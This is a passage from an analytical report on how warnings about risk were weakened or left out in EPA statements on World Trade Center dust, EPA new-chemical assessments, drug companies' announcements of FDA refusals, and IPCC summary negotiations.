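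Rescue and recovery workers who came later might have avoided some harm. In a Mount Sinai School of Medicine programme, 78% of the workers examined had had lung ailments in the months after the attack. The EPA advised workers to wear respirators and supplied 22,100 by 22 September, but many went without because they were hurrying to find survivors or because a mask made it hard to talk. The public reassurances undermined advice to wear respirators in at least one case. The laboratory director of a testing firm said that a construction company took "safe" to include the disaster site and questioned his advice that its workers wear respirators. But enforcement probably mattered more than wording. Only 30% to 50% of workers at the site wore respirators, against about 90% at the landfill where others sorted the same debris and managers threatened to discipline anyone who did not wear one.

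Indoor cleaning offers the strongest case that better statements would have prevented harm. The EPA's releases sent residents to the city health department, which told them to use wet cloths and a vacuum with a fine filter and said they did not need a mask. Asbestos specialists told the investigators that people who cleaned their own homes should at least have worn respirators. The earliest public EPA advice to hire professionals that the investigators found was in a television interview with Whitman on 26 October, more than six weeks after the collapse. In early 2002, doctors examined 418 day labourers who had cleaned nearby buildings. Most reported symptoms, such as coughing and chest tightness, that had begun or worsened since the attack. Their employers had generally not given them respirators or told them what was in the dust.

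Better advice would still have reached only some of these people. When the city surveyed residents near the site in late October, only 40% said they had cleaned their homes as the health department recommended, and hiring professionals would have cost far more than wet mopping. By March 2002, 70% of New Yorkers in a telephone poll did not believe the government's assurances about the air near the site. A cautious statement in September might have preserved more of the public's trust.

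For people outdoors and away from the site, Whitman's reassurance may have been largely right about long-term effects. An EPA draft evaluation concluded that the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public after the first few days, and independent experts mostly agreed about asbestos. Those judgements were made by 2003, before most asbestos cancers would have had time to appear. Indoors, a city and federal study of 59 apartments estimated that the added risk of cancer or other serious lung disease was above 1 in 10,000 if nobody cleaned the apartments again.

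In September 2026 New York City released more than 170,000 pages of records. They include a 2001 memo in which an EPA scientist estimated residents' cancer risk to be as high as 1 in 10, according to AirQualityNews' *EPA scientist’s 2001 memo reveals WTC dust posed extreme cancer risk* (2026). This one scientist's estimate would be hard to check now because nobody measured how much dust most residents breathed while they cleaned.

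## Risk assessments of new chemicals at the EPA, 2019 to 2026

In June 2021, four of the EPA toxicologists and chemists who assess new chemicals before companies may sell them complained that managers had deleted hazards from their assessments, pressed them to change their conclusions and punished them for objecting. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents whistleblowers, filed the complaint. A fifth scientist also reported retaliation. The EPA's Office of Inspector General investigated the dispute, two decades after its report on edited warnings about the World Trade Center dust.

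### How the EPA reviews a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before it puts a new chemical on the US market, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. When the disputes began, one division assessed the hazards, another decided how to manage them, and the deputy director of the Office of Pollution Prevention and Toxics then approved the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 13 steps in the current process, according to National Law Review's *GAO WatchBlog Item Looks at Earlier Report on EPA's New Chemicals Program* (2025).

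Health assessors often have little or no test data on a new chemical, so they use a known chemical with a similar structure, called an analogue. They take a "point of departure" from the analogue's animal studies, usually the lowest dose that caused harm. The lower that dose, the more dangerous the new chemical appears at a given exposure. Choosing a different analogue can therefore reduce or remove a hazard in the assessment. A witness quoted in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) said the division had no written guidance on how to choose an analogue.

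A hazard finding can be expensive for the company. The hazard must appear on the chemical's safety data sheet, which employers must make available to their workers. The EPA can also require protective equipment, limit the chemical's uses or ban it. Since 2016 it has regulated new chemicals through consent orders, which it negotiates with the company. Officials tell the company their tentative conclusion, and the company can dispute it or send more data. The division must consider everything the company sends, however late. An average case goes through two or three rounds of this. One witness told the investigators that assessments listing fewer hazards were finished sooner.

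In 2016 Congress amended the law to require a full assessment of every new chemical within the existing 90-day deadline. Until then the division had fully assessed about a fifth of them. It got no extra staff, and managers said that everyone knew meeting the deadline was impossible. Unfinished cases piled up, and political appointees demanded weekly explanations. One witness described the pressure as "pushing us like animals in a farm".

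### What happened to the drafts

The table shows five disputed assessments. The first three come from The Intercept's *EPA Exposed*, an investigation that named the four scientists and drew on their emails and meeting summaries. The last two come from the inspector general's investigation. PFAS are a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and PFOA, one of the best known, poses cancer and developmental risks.

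| Chemical | The author's draft | The later text | Did the author know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient of a cleaning product, January 2020 | Birth defects and miscarriages in rats | Both omitted, then partly restored, with no warning on the safety data sheet | Not until afterwards |
| Chemical with no company studies, 2019 to 2020 | Likely exposure more than 15,000 times the safety limit | A slight risk that protective gear could control | Not until afterwards |
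| PFAS compound | PFOA as one of the closest analogues | A less toxic analogue, which by the author's estimate made the risk look 33 times smaller | The author had already left the office |
| Chemical whose analogue was tested in peanut oil, 2020 to 2021 | Harm to reproduction | Harm to reproduction removed | Yes, and objected |
| Chemical whose maker was "ready for a fight", 2020 | Harm to the developing fetus | Conclusions altered, using a study the author had rejected | Yes, and objected |

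Martin Phillips, a chemist, and a colleague had assessed the cleaning ingredient, and their assessment included birth defects and miscarriages. The company did not want the warning. The day after Phillips finished, a company representative who had recently worked in the same EPA division met with his supervisor and several colleagues, but Phillips was not invited. The next day, someone uploaded a new assessment that left out the birth defects and miscarriages. Phillips asked for the original to be restored, and at a hostile meeting a senior science adviser called him "passive aggressive". The safety data sheet never included a warning for pregnant workers.

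This is the clearest case of weakening among the five. Phillips had not agreed to the change, and he mentions no new data or written reason for it. But this is only his side of the story, and when The Intercept asked about the complaint, the EPA replied only that it took such allegations seriously. The EPA Office of Inspector General confirmed a similar change. In May 2020, the senior science adviser and a colleague altered the points of departure in a finished assessment, removing reproductive toxicity from the safety data sheet. The adviser acknowledged the change, and the author emailed an objection.

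The 15,000-fold figure also needs careful interpretation. Phillips had no studies of the chemical, so he used the values that EPA guidance prescribes for its chemical class. An assessor with better information might reasonably replace these deliberately general values. However, The Intercept reports that the second assessment departed from the guidance. The EPA should have given at least Phillips a written explanation for such a large difference.

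The last two disputes were about chemistry, and the managers' position was stronger. In the peanut oil case, the closest analogue was an ester, a type of compound that enzymes in the body break down. The study had given it to animals in arachis (peanut) oil, which is also an ester. The assessor argued that the oil would occupy the enzymes, so the animals would produce less of the harmful breakdown product and the chemical would look safer than it was. The assessor therefore used a study in which the breakdown product harmed reproduction.

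According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the deputy director called this draft "disappointing" and suspected that the assessor had chosen the study because it gave an extreme result. The company also objected. In July 2020 the senior science adviser told the company it was "raising valid points", and in August told it that the EPA would drop the reproductive hazard.

In the other case, the company had studies of the new chemical itself, which showed little or no harm to the fetus. The assessor dismissed them because they too had used an oil of the same class as the chemical. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company telephoned a senior official in August 2020, and managers edited the draft later that month. Someone asked in a comment, in capitals, why anyone would use "this poor study" when there was so much data on the chemical. The author resubmitted the draft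 with the same analogue, and managers worked on it for months before the conclusions changed.

Tests of a chemical are normally better evidence than tests of something it may turn into, so the managers had a reasonable scientific argument. The assessors' doubt about the oil was also reasonable, and it applied to the studies the managers preferred. Until someone determines whether the oil hid the effect, nobody can say whether the edits weakened the assessment or corrected it. A company's threat to fight does not make its argument wrong. But the EPA could have told workers about the breakdown product and the doubt over the oil instead of choosing one study and dropping the hazard.

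### When the authors won

Some drafts were not weakened. Sarah Gallagher, one of the four scientists, told The Intercept that supervisors had asked her to record reduced fetal weight in rats as an effect on the mothers. Gallagher refused to make the change, which would have kept the risk to the fetus off the safety data sheet.

The inspector general's office describes what appears to be the same dispute. The assessor wrote in June 2020 that the proposed change "would not be protective of the developmental effects". Managers and assessors discussed the change at their weekly meeting and agreed with the assessor. The objection still had repercussions for the assessor, as the senior science adviser afterwards suggested letting the assessor write up the case to "build the record" of the assessor's performance.

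In February 2021 Elyse Osterweil, another of the four, reviewed a chemical that had made rats lethargic and unsteady after a single dose. Some fell into a coma and some died. Osterweil wanted more data. A supervisor repeatedly told her to look at the study again and suggested that "maybe the hazards will go away". Osterweil considered giving in but decided she could not. William Irwin, the fourth scientist, said that the science adviser had shouted at him to delete hazards because the company was furious. Irwin kept them and added that the chemical caused cancer.

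The scientists who complained were the ones who had held out, so their cases cannot show how often others gave in. If an assessor removed a hazard after being asked a third time to look again, the file would show the assessor and manager in agreement.

### The managers' defence

Managers thought some assessors saw danger everywhere. The deputy director complained in a message that they were "trying to indict every chemical" and wrote in an email that their failure to follow her approach "could be considered insubordination". She declined to be interviewed, so the inspector general's account of her views comes from her messages and from colleagues. The science adviser testified that one assessor's drafts lacked explanations and always needed extensive revision, and that the group engaged in "group think".

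Other managers accepted that the questions were legitimate but objected to the delay. One wrote that an assessor could not "hold late cases hostage". A supervisor told the investigators that staff had to resolve disagreements and compromise to finish the work. Two responses to the draft findings argued that the ratings measured whether scientists met deadlines, that the agency's strategic plan stressed those deadlines, and that the EPA had not yet published its guidance on scientific disagreement. They also pointed out that a supervisor had raised one rating after the scientist contested it.

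Manufacturers, for their part, complained that the backlog was holding up technologies such as electric vehicles and semiconductors, according to *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024). Over-warning is also a danger if safety data sheets list a hazard for every chemical that resembles something harmful. Kyla Bennett, PEER's science policy director, asked in reply, "Shouldn't they be conservative?"

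Between June 2016 and November 2022 the EPA completed 3,830 reviews of new chemicals and barred none, according to PEER's *IG Report Finds EPA New Chemical Review Process Badly Broken*. These results give little sign that cautious assessors were keeping chemicals off the market, but they do not prove the reviews were lax, because the agency can impose conditions instead of a ban.

The argument from deadlines is weaker than the argument about science. A deadline is a good reason for a manager to end a discussion and take responsibility for the decision, but it has no bearing on whether a chemical harms a fetus. An assessor who compromises on that point to save time makes the text less accurate.

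### The 2024 reports on retaliation

In September 2024 the inspector general's office published five reports, one for each scientist, and upheld three of the complaints. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) names the three scientists as Gallagher, Phillips and Irwin.

The investigators first asked whether a manager knew about a scientist's dissent and acted against the scientist soon afterwards. If so, the EPA had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. In all three upheld cases, the EPA failed to show this for a lower performance rating in 2020. One supervisor had written in the evaluation that "differences of opinion" caused the delays. Another said that a scientist also had late work unrelated to any disagreement, but produced no supporting documents. The office also found that managers had wrongly withheld an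 award from one scientist and wrongly transferred another out of new-chemicals work.

The investigators rejected many of the other claims. The Intercept had reported that Gallagher, Irwin and Phillips all had to leave the office after resisting changes, but the investigators found only one of the transfers retaliatory. One of the other two scientists had asked to move, and a supervisor had planned the other's move months earlier. The investigators did not find the failed job applications retaliatory either, because the EPA could show other reasons for them. In one complaint they did not uphold, they found that the agency had documented its reasons independently of the dissent.

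The scientists had also complained of shouting and insults. Managers had called them "piranhas" and "pot stirrers". Whistleblower law covers decisions about pay, positions and performance ratings. It does not usually cover shouting or insults, although these may be enough to make another assessor delete a hazard from an assessment.

The investigators examined the disputes over analogues to establish that the scientists had expressed scientific opinions, and did not decide who was right. Their finding that managers punished dissent makes the complaints more credible, because it shows that scientists risked punishment by objecting, but it does not prove that any particular deletion was wrong. PEER said in 2024 that the office would soon publish separate reports on the assessments themselves.

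The same office had judged the substance of an edit in June 2024, when it examined the EPA's assessment of PFBS, another PFAS compound. The assessment was almost complete in the last days of the first Trump administration when a political appointee ordered a review, and the agency replaced single toxicity values with less protective ranges. The office found that this had exposed the public to health risks and broken with the normal clearance process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-era EPA Meddled in PFAS Science, Agency Watchdog Finds* (2024).

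### Which safeguards held

The EPA had no procedure for recording or resolving scientific disagreements over new chemicals until it issued guidance in October 2020. The deputy director and the science adviser, who were both outside the assessors' chain of command, edited drafts without formally ordering any change. The assessors wrote back, and nobody was responsible for ending the exchange. A written dissent attached to the file, like the objections that FDA managers attached to Mosholder's memo on antidepressants, would have preserved the author's view and let the agency meet its deadline.

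PEER also says that the programme did not track edits, so the public could not learn who had changed an assessment or why. The EPA Office of Inspector General criticised the programme's procedures in a 2023 audit, *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program*. According to PEER, the audit found that the division had not complied with record-keeping and quality assurance requirements and had no final procedures for hazard assessments. The audit concluded that the EPA lacked "reasonable assurance" that its reviews were dealing properly with risks. The agency accepted the audit's recommendations.

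The scientific integrity policy proved more useful. The 2012 version protects employees who express a differing scientific opinion, which whistleblower law does not clearly do. Two of the three upheld complaints rested on that policy alone. But the penalties for breaking it are uncertain. When a manager breaks the Whistleblower Protection Act, the head of the agency must propose a suspension of at least three days. The inspector general's office noted that the policy does not specify whether this rule applies when a manager breaks only the policy.

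The EPA mishandled the complaint itself. PEER had sent a copy with the scientists' names to the head of the chemicals office, who forwarded it to senior staff. The next day the office's own scientific integrity official sent it to everyone mentioned in it. The official noted in the email that the four were entitled to protection as whistleblowers, but left their names in. Experts told The Intercept (2021) that this was not good practice.

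The independent investigator took more than three years from the complaint to establish what had happened. By then, many of the managers had left the EPA voluntarily. The investigator's office could recommend corrective action but could not order it. PEER says one of the managers won a "Manager of the Year" award two months after retaliating.

### From 2024 to 2026

The EPA blamed political pressure under the first Trump administration and said it had since restored scientific integrity. It cited staff surveys in which 76% of employees reviewing new chemicals in 2020 and 100% of the New Chemicals Division in 2023 said their manager respected them. Michal Freedhoff, head of the chemicals office, promised managers refresher training on scientific integrity and whistleblower law, according to MedPage Today's *EPA Scientists Say They Were Pressured to Downplay Health Harms From Chemicals*.

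The inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, partly supported the agency's account. He told lawmakers that his office had found no direct retaliation after 2020. He also said that the EPA was resisting a rule that would require its scientific integrity staff to report political interference to his office promptly, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. Bennett said that both the retaliation and the scientific problems were continuing. She based this on conversations with current staff, which outsiders cannot check, but Osterweil's dispute over the rat study took place after the change of administration.

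In 2025 the EPA restored its 2012 integrity policy, which the inspector general had applied. The policy protects dissent but leaves the penalty unclear, and it does not define a "differing scientific opinion". The October 2020 guidance defined the term to cover disputes about data and conclusions but not about policy.

The programme's workload has remained a problem. In May 2026 the inspector general's office listed the EPA's trouble meeting legal requirements for the safe use of chemicals among the agency's six most serious management challenges (National Law Review, *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*, 2026). Thousands of employees had left the agency by then, and the inspector general's report also warned about the effects of its reorganisation (Bogardus, *Reorg may hinder EPA's mission, watchdog says*, 2026). If the chemicals office loses experienced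 assessors while the 90-day limit stays, the pressure that managers described in 2020 could return.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Update July 2026* (2026) lists the reports the office expected to issue between July and September. None concerns the altered assessments, but the list would not include reports already published.

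## What companies announced when the FDA refused their drugs

The disputes over chemical assessments became public only because scientists complained, and cases found that way don't show how common a problem is. With drug refusals, the problem can be counted. When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and the company usually announces the refusal in a press release. For years, outsiders normally saw only the press release, while the FDA had both documents.

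The FDA refuses a drug by sending the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. These may concern the drug's safety or effectiveness, the statistical analysis or the factory. The agency may also recommend next steps, such as another trial. A refusal isn't necessarily final, because the company can fix the problems and resubmit its application.

A company's staff write the press release with the FDA's letter in hand, so if they leave out one of the letter's safety concerns, they do so knowing that the agency raised it. However, the release is not an edited version of the letter, as the Vioxx label was of the FDA's proposal, and the company is free to disagree with the agency.

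### Why the FDA kept the letters confidential

The FDA long treated unapproved drug applications, including its letters refusing them, as confidential. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's guide for drug companies, says a letter's contents became public only if the company disclosed them, someone obtained a heavily redacted copy through a Freedom of Information Act request, or the FDA later approved the drug and published the letter with the rest of its file. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a mandate to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

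Secrecy had a commercial justification, because an application contains trade secrets and a rival could learn from the FDA's criticisms how a competitor's drug was faring and which mistakes to avoid. Two lawyers, Karst and Torrente, noted in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), a critique on an FDA law blog, that companies already watched public registers of drug studies for this kind of information.

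In May 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each letter as soon as the agency sent it. Companies replied that publishing the letters without their permission would be illegal. The FDA did not adopt the proposal, and its researchers began measuring what information the public was missing.

### Lurie's count

Peter Lurie, an FDA associate commissioner, and five colleagues published *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in 2015. They studied all 61 complete response letters that the FDA's drug centre sent as its first answer to an application between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. Including every such letter avoided the selection bias of litigation documents.

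The FDA researchers divided each letter into separate statements and sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, explained that if the FDA had found a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured, that counted as three statements. The researchers then divided the company's press release in the same way. A statement in the release matched one in the letter if it covered the same issue, even if the company used different words or disagreed with the FDA.

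| What the FDA wrote | Total | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher mortality among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18%), and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. In these 24 cases, about two in five, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Some readers may not have realised that the FDA had refused the drug, since "complete response" doesn't sound like a rejection. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug.

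In most of the letters, the FDA cited problems with safety or efficacy, not just technicalities. It cited both in 29 letters and neither in only 13% of all the letters.

Suppose the FDA gives a company 11 reasons for refusing a heart drug, which is about the average number of statements per letter in the study. Three concern efficacy, two concern safety and six concern other matters, such as manufacturing. One of the safety statements is that more patients died on the drug than on placebo. The company announces only that the FDA wants another trial to confirm the benefit and more information about the factory. Two statements match, so the company has disclosed 18% of the reasons, which is better than the study's average, but the public doesn't know about the deaths. A second company that received the same letter and announced only the deaths would score 9%, even though it would have told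 the public more.

### What the count can and cannot show

As the example suggests, the 14% figure gives a trivial query about paperwork the same weight as a finding that patients died, which was Karst and Torrente's main objection. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important, but does not require them to repeat everything a regulator tells them. Lurie and colleagues did not sort the 687 statements by importance, so a company could have omitted most of them and still met its legal duty. The two lawyers also complained that the study did not say how many of the companies were subject to the reporting rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

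This objection weakens the headline figure much more than it weakens the last two rows of the table. A new trial can take years and cost a great deal of money, so it is hard to see how a request for one could be immaterial to investors, yet 13 of the 32 companies that received such a request did not mention it in a press release. Higher mortality matters to patients whatever its effect on the share price. Seven letters are too few to support a general rate, and a difference in deaths can be due to chance, but the company could have reported the deaths and explained that they might be due to chance.

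Companies also announced refusals in SEC filings. For 33 letters, the company mentioned the refusal in both a press release and a filing, and in seven of those cases the filing gave more information from the letter. Counting the filings would have raised the disclosure rate somewhat, as would leaving out the companies that issued no release. Companies that issued a release still disclosed only about a sixth of the FDA's statements, assuming their letters were of average length.

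The researchers compared the FDA's letters with the companies' releases, but did not interview the people who wrote the releases or see their drafts. They measured what was omitted and could not tell whether an executive wanted to hide a problem, a lawyer cut the text to what could be defended, or a press officer thought readers wouldn't understand it. When the FDA began publishing letters in July 2025, it cited the study after stating that companies "often misrepresent the rationale behind FDA's decision", and said they had "avoided" mentioning 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. The percentage is right, because 289 of the 341 statements on those subjects had no match in the releases. But "misrepresent" and "avoided" are claims about honesty and motive, which the researchers did not test.

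All six researchers worked for the FDA, which wanted the power to publish its letters. Karst and Torrente called the paper "more of a directed advocacy piece" and suspected that the agency was frustrated at having to keep quiet while companies portrayed it as overcautious or arbitrary. Outsiders could not check how the researchers matched the letters to the companies' announcements, because the letters were confidential. However, the abstract gives counts as well as percentages, and the researchers acknowledged that any publication of the letters would have to protect trade secrets.

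A later FDA study found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. The agency sometimes refuses to begin reviewing an application because it is too deficient, and tells the company so in a refuse-to-file letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them and made public 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5%), although about 85% of the reasons were scientific. Robert Temple, who had defended to Congress the FDA's handling of Mosholder's analysis, co-wrote the study.

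### Antidepressant trials in the journals

The FDA's files also allow a comparison with medical journals. The agency's reviews include failed trials because it learns which trials a company plans to rely on before anyone knows their results, as *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* explains. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's reviews to the journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51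 (94%), while the FDA's files had 38 out of 74 (51%). This inflated the drugs' benefits without directly hiding a risk, but doctors weigh benefits against risks. Like Lurie, Turner could not identify the cause. Companies may have held back the failures, or journals may have rejected them.

### The FDA publishes its letters

In 2015, Lurie and colleagues listed three remedies: companies could release their letters, companies could write fuller announcements, or the FDA could publish the letters itself. They thought the third would probably require new regulations. According to CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, the FDA took the same position until Commissioner Marty Makary ordered publication without new regulations.

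In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 into a public database. All of them concerned drugs that the agency had later approved, and most were already public in the approval files, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them.

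The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details before it publishes a rejection letter, but leaves in the names of the company and the drug. Debevoise found that the agency often redacts a great deal about manufacturing and product quality, and much less about clinical trials and statistics. Readers can therefore check a company's claim that its only problem was the factory, because any objection to the trials would normally still be visible, but they will find it much harder to judge how serious the factory's problem was.

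How promptly the FDA publishes its refusal letters has varied. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to change the policy, and the agency stopped publishing new letters that month without announcing it. The FDA's parent department confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July, and two days later the agency posted 14 letters. Fierce Biotech reported that the oldest dated from 23 April, and BioSpace found one sent on 9 July, so the delays ranged from a day to 11 weeks. The FDA then said that the pause was over. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause, but by 2 December the agency had posted two prominent refusals from November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

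These gaps matter because investors and journalists react to a refusal on the day the company announces it. A letter published 11 weeks later can show that the press release was misleading, but only after people have acted on it.

### The companies' objections

The petition asked the FDA, at a minimum, to warn a company before publishing its letter and let it propose redactions. It argued that the FDA might otherwise reveal commercially sensitive information, and that the public could misread a badly redacted letter. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that releasing letters on unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Eglovitch's *Expert*, 2026). Her firm had objected to the policy within a week of its announcement in September 2025 (Arnold & Porter's *Transparency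 So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition*, 2025). Some experts also doubt that informing investors is the FDA's job, according to BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*.

The FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the database's introductory page, cites the Freedom of Information Act, the main drug statute and the agency's disclosure rules as the legal basis for the policy. But the agency has also asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose deficiencies in safety and efficacy data, and it planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Both moves suggest that the FDA does not consider its current legal position secure.

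The request for notice is reasonable, and the FDA could grant it without giving up the policy. In Europe, companies must justify each redaction they want, and the regulator decides. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a similar proposal for the FDA from Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen. Companies would identify the passages they want redacted by page and line and explain why each is confidential. Lenarczyk and her co-authors also want a fixed deadline for publication and a short, neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. Without the deadline, companies could use a notice period to delay bad news. Fear of misinterpretation is a better reason to let companies publish a reply than to withhold the letter.

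### Have announcements changed?

Companies now have a stronger reason to write fuller announcements. Debevoise advises them to assume that every letter will become public and to avoid wording that could seem to minimise the FDA's concerns, because shareholders who sue can compare the announcement with the letter. The evidence on whether companies follow this advice is still anecdotal. Nobody seems to have repeated Lurie's count for announcements made since September 2025, although outsiders could now do so for the letters in the database.

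Two companies' announcements are mildly encouraging. When the FDA refused Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease in February 2026, the company published the FDA's letter with the news, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to be part of the new openness (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). In November, Summit Therapeutics announced the refusal of its lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, and said the central reason was that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) also attributed the refusal to the drug's initial failure to extend survival. Summit added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown a statistically significant improvement in survival. The company is entitled to make that argument,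 and readers can now check it against the FDA's letter.

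## Climate summaries, air accident reports and share prospectuses: three procedures for handling edits

The FDA now publishes its refusal letters, but often after investors have reacted to the company's own announcement. Some other institutions decide in advance who may edit a text about risk and what record of the edits must be kept. Governments edit the summaries of UN climate reports under published rules. Countries with a stake in an air accident can attach their disagreements to the official report. Companies that sell shares to the American public are liable for risks they leave out, and the regulator later publishes its criticisms of their drafts.

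### Climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, periodically assesses the published research on climate change. Volunteer scientists write the chapters and a Technical Summary, and the co-chairs of each working group are responsible for drafting a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. In her 2024 chapter *The Politics of Approval*, the political scientist Hannah Hughes calls this shorter summary the IPCC's most widely read and influential text.

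Governments "approve" the summary, which means that delegates discuss it line by line until they agree on it. They only "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but don't negotiate their wording (IPCC, 2024). Under the IPCC's rules, the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the chapters' lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that it is (IPCC, 2013). The rules don't give the authors a written veto, but the authors attend the session and often redraft disputed sentences themselves. If the two texts still differ, the authors may change the chapters to match the summary, but they must list those changes in writing. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts it sent out for review, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can compare versions without going to court.

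Governments severely tested this procedure in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of a volume on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that divided countries into four groups by income. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), an observer's record of the session, describes three days of argument over these figures in a contact group, a smaller meeting set up to settle a dispute.

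The authors said that income was the best single predictor of a country's emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups best captured the differences between countries. Several developing countries objected that the World Bank had devised the categories for other purposes, that income did not "capture history", and that negotiators would use the figures in talks on a new climate treaty. They also objected that assigning countries to groups by their income at one point in time biased the results. A country that industrialises quickly may move up a group and take its fast-growing emissions with it, which makes the group's past growth look steeper. This was a reasonable point, and a footnote could have explained it.

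The authors offered to keep nearly the same groups and remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, but some countries refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures, and the delegates agreed. The table shows what happened to these and some other passages.

| Subject | Draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions by income group | Three figures and accompanying text | Removed |
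| Emissions by region | One figure | Removed |
| Where to find the evidence behind the removed text | References to two sections of the chapters | Removed |
| Pace of growth | Faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | "Larger absolute decadal increases toward the end" of 1970–2010 |
| Role of fossil fuels | 80% of emissions growth in 2000–2010 | With industrial processes, about 78% of growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 |
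| Warming without further action | Higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | Removed |

Removing the references made the deletion worse, because readers of the summary no longer had any sign that the evidence was still in the chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others argued that no reference to deleted text should remain, while the United States, France, Norway and others wanted to keep the references.

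Two of the other edits did little harm. The share of emissions growth due to fossil fuels hardly changed, although Saudi Arabia had expected the longer period to make it look smaller. The approved text also still said that emissions had grown by 2.2% a year in 2000–2010 and 1.3% a year in the previous three decades.

Only the last row concerns how dangerous climate change could be. China suggested that deletion, and the Bulletin gives no reason for it. Readers could still see that very high temperatures were possible, because the approved summary gave a range of warming by 2100 that ran up to 7.8°C once uncertainty about the climate's response was included. The income figures concerned who was responsible for emissions. Removing them did not lower the estimate of the danger, but it hid a fact that governments needed in order to reduce that danger.

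The best-known criticism came from Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) contains his letter to the co-chairs about the summary's section on that subject. The delegates reached the section at about ten on the last Friday night and soon sent it to a contact group, which had two hours to produce an acceptable text. Many members of the group were their countries' negotiators in the climate treaty talks, so they were editing an assessment of their own work. They removed almost 75% of the section, including nearly all its explanations and examples. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed, because a single objection can hold up the whole summary. Stavins blamed the structure of the process rather than the delegates, who were doing their jobs, and suggested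 that the IPCC direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapters' own summaries instead.

The co-chairs replied 11 days later, in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They accepted that the deletions had happened because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. But they pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text, which they called scientifically credible. They wrote that the text reflected what governments could agree on at the time, although scientists might wish for wider agreement. They also noted, as Stavins had, that the deletions did not affect the Technical Summary or the chapters.

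The authors' agreement shows that they considered the surviving sentences true, which is less than the co-chairs suggested. In the dispute over income groups, the authors themselves proposed deleting the related text because the only wording left, such as "some other countries", was uninformative. Requiring the summary to be consistent with the chapters catches false statements but not omissions, since a shorter summary can still be consistent with them. The requirement for consensus also makes deletion easier than addition. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a session that cannot agree on a passage can decide to delete it.

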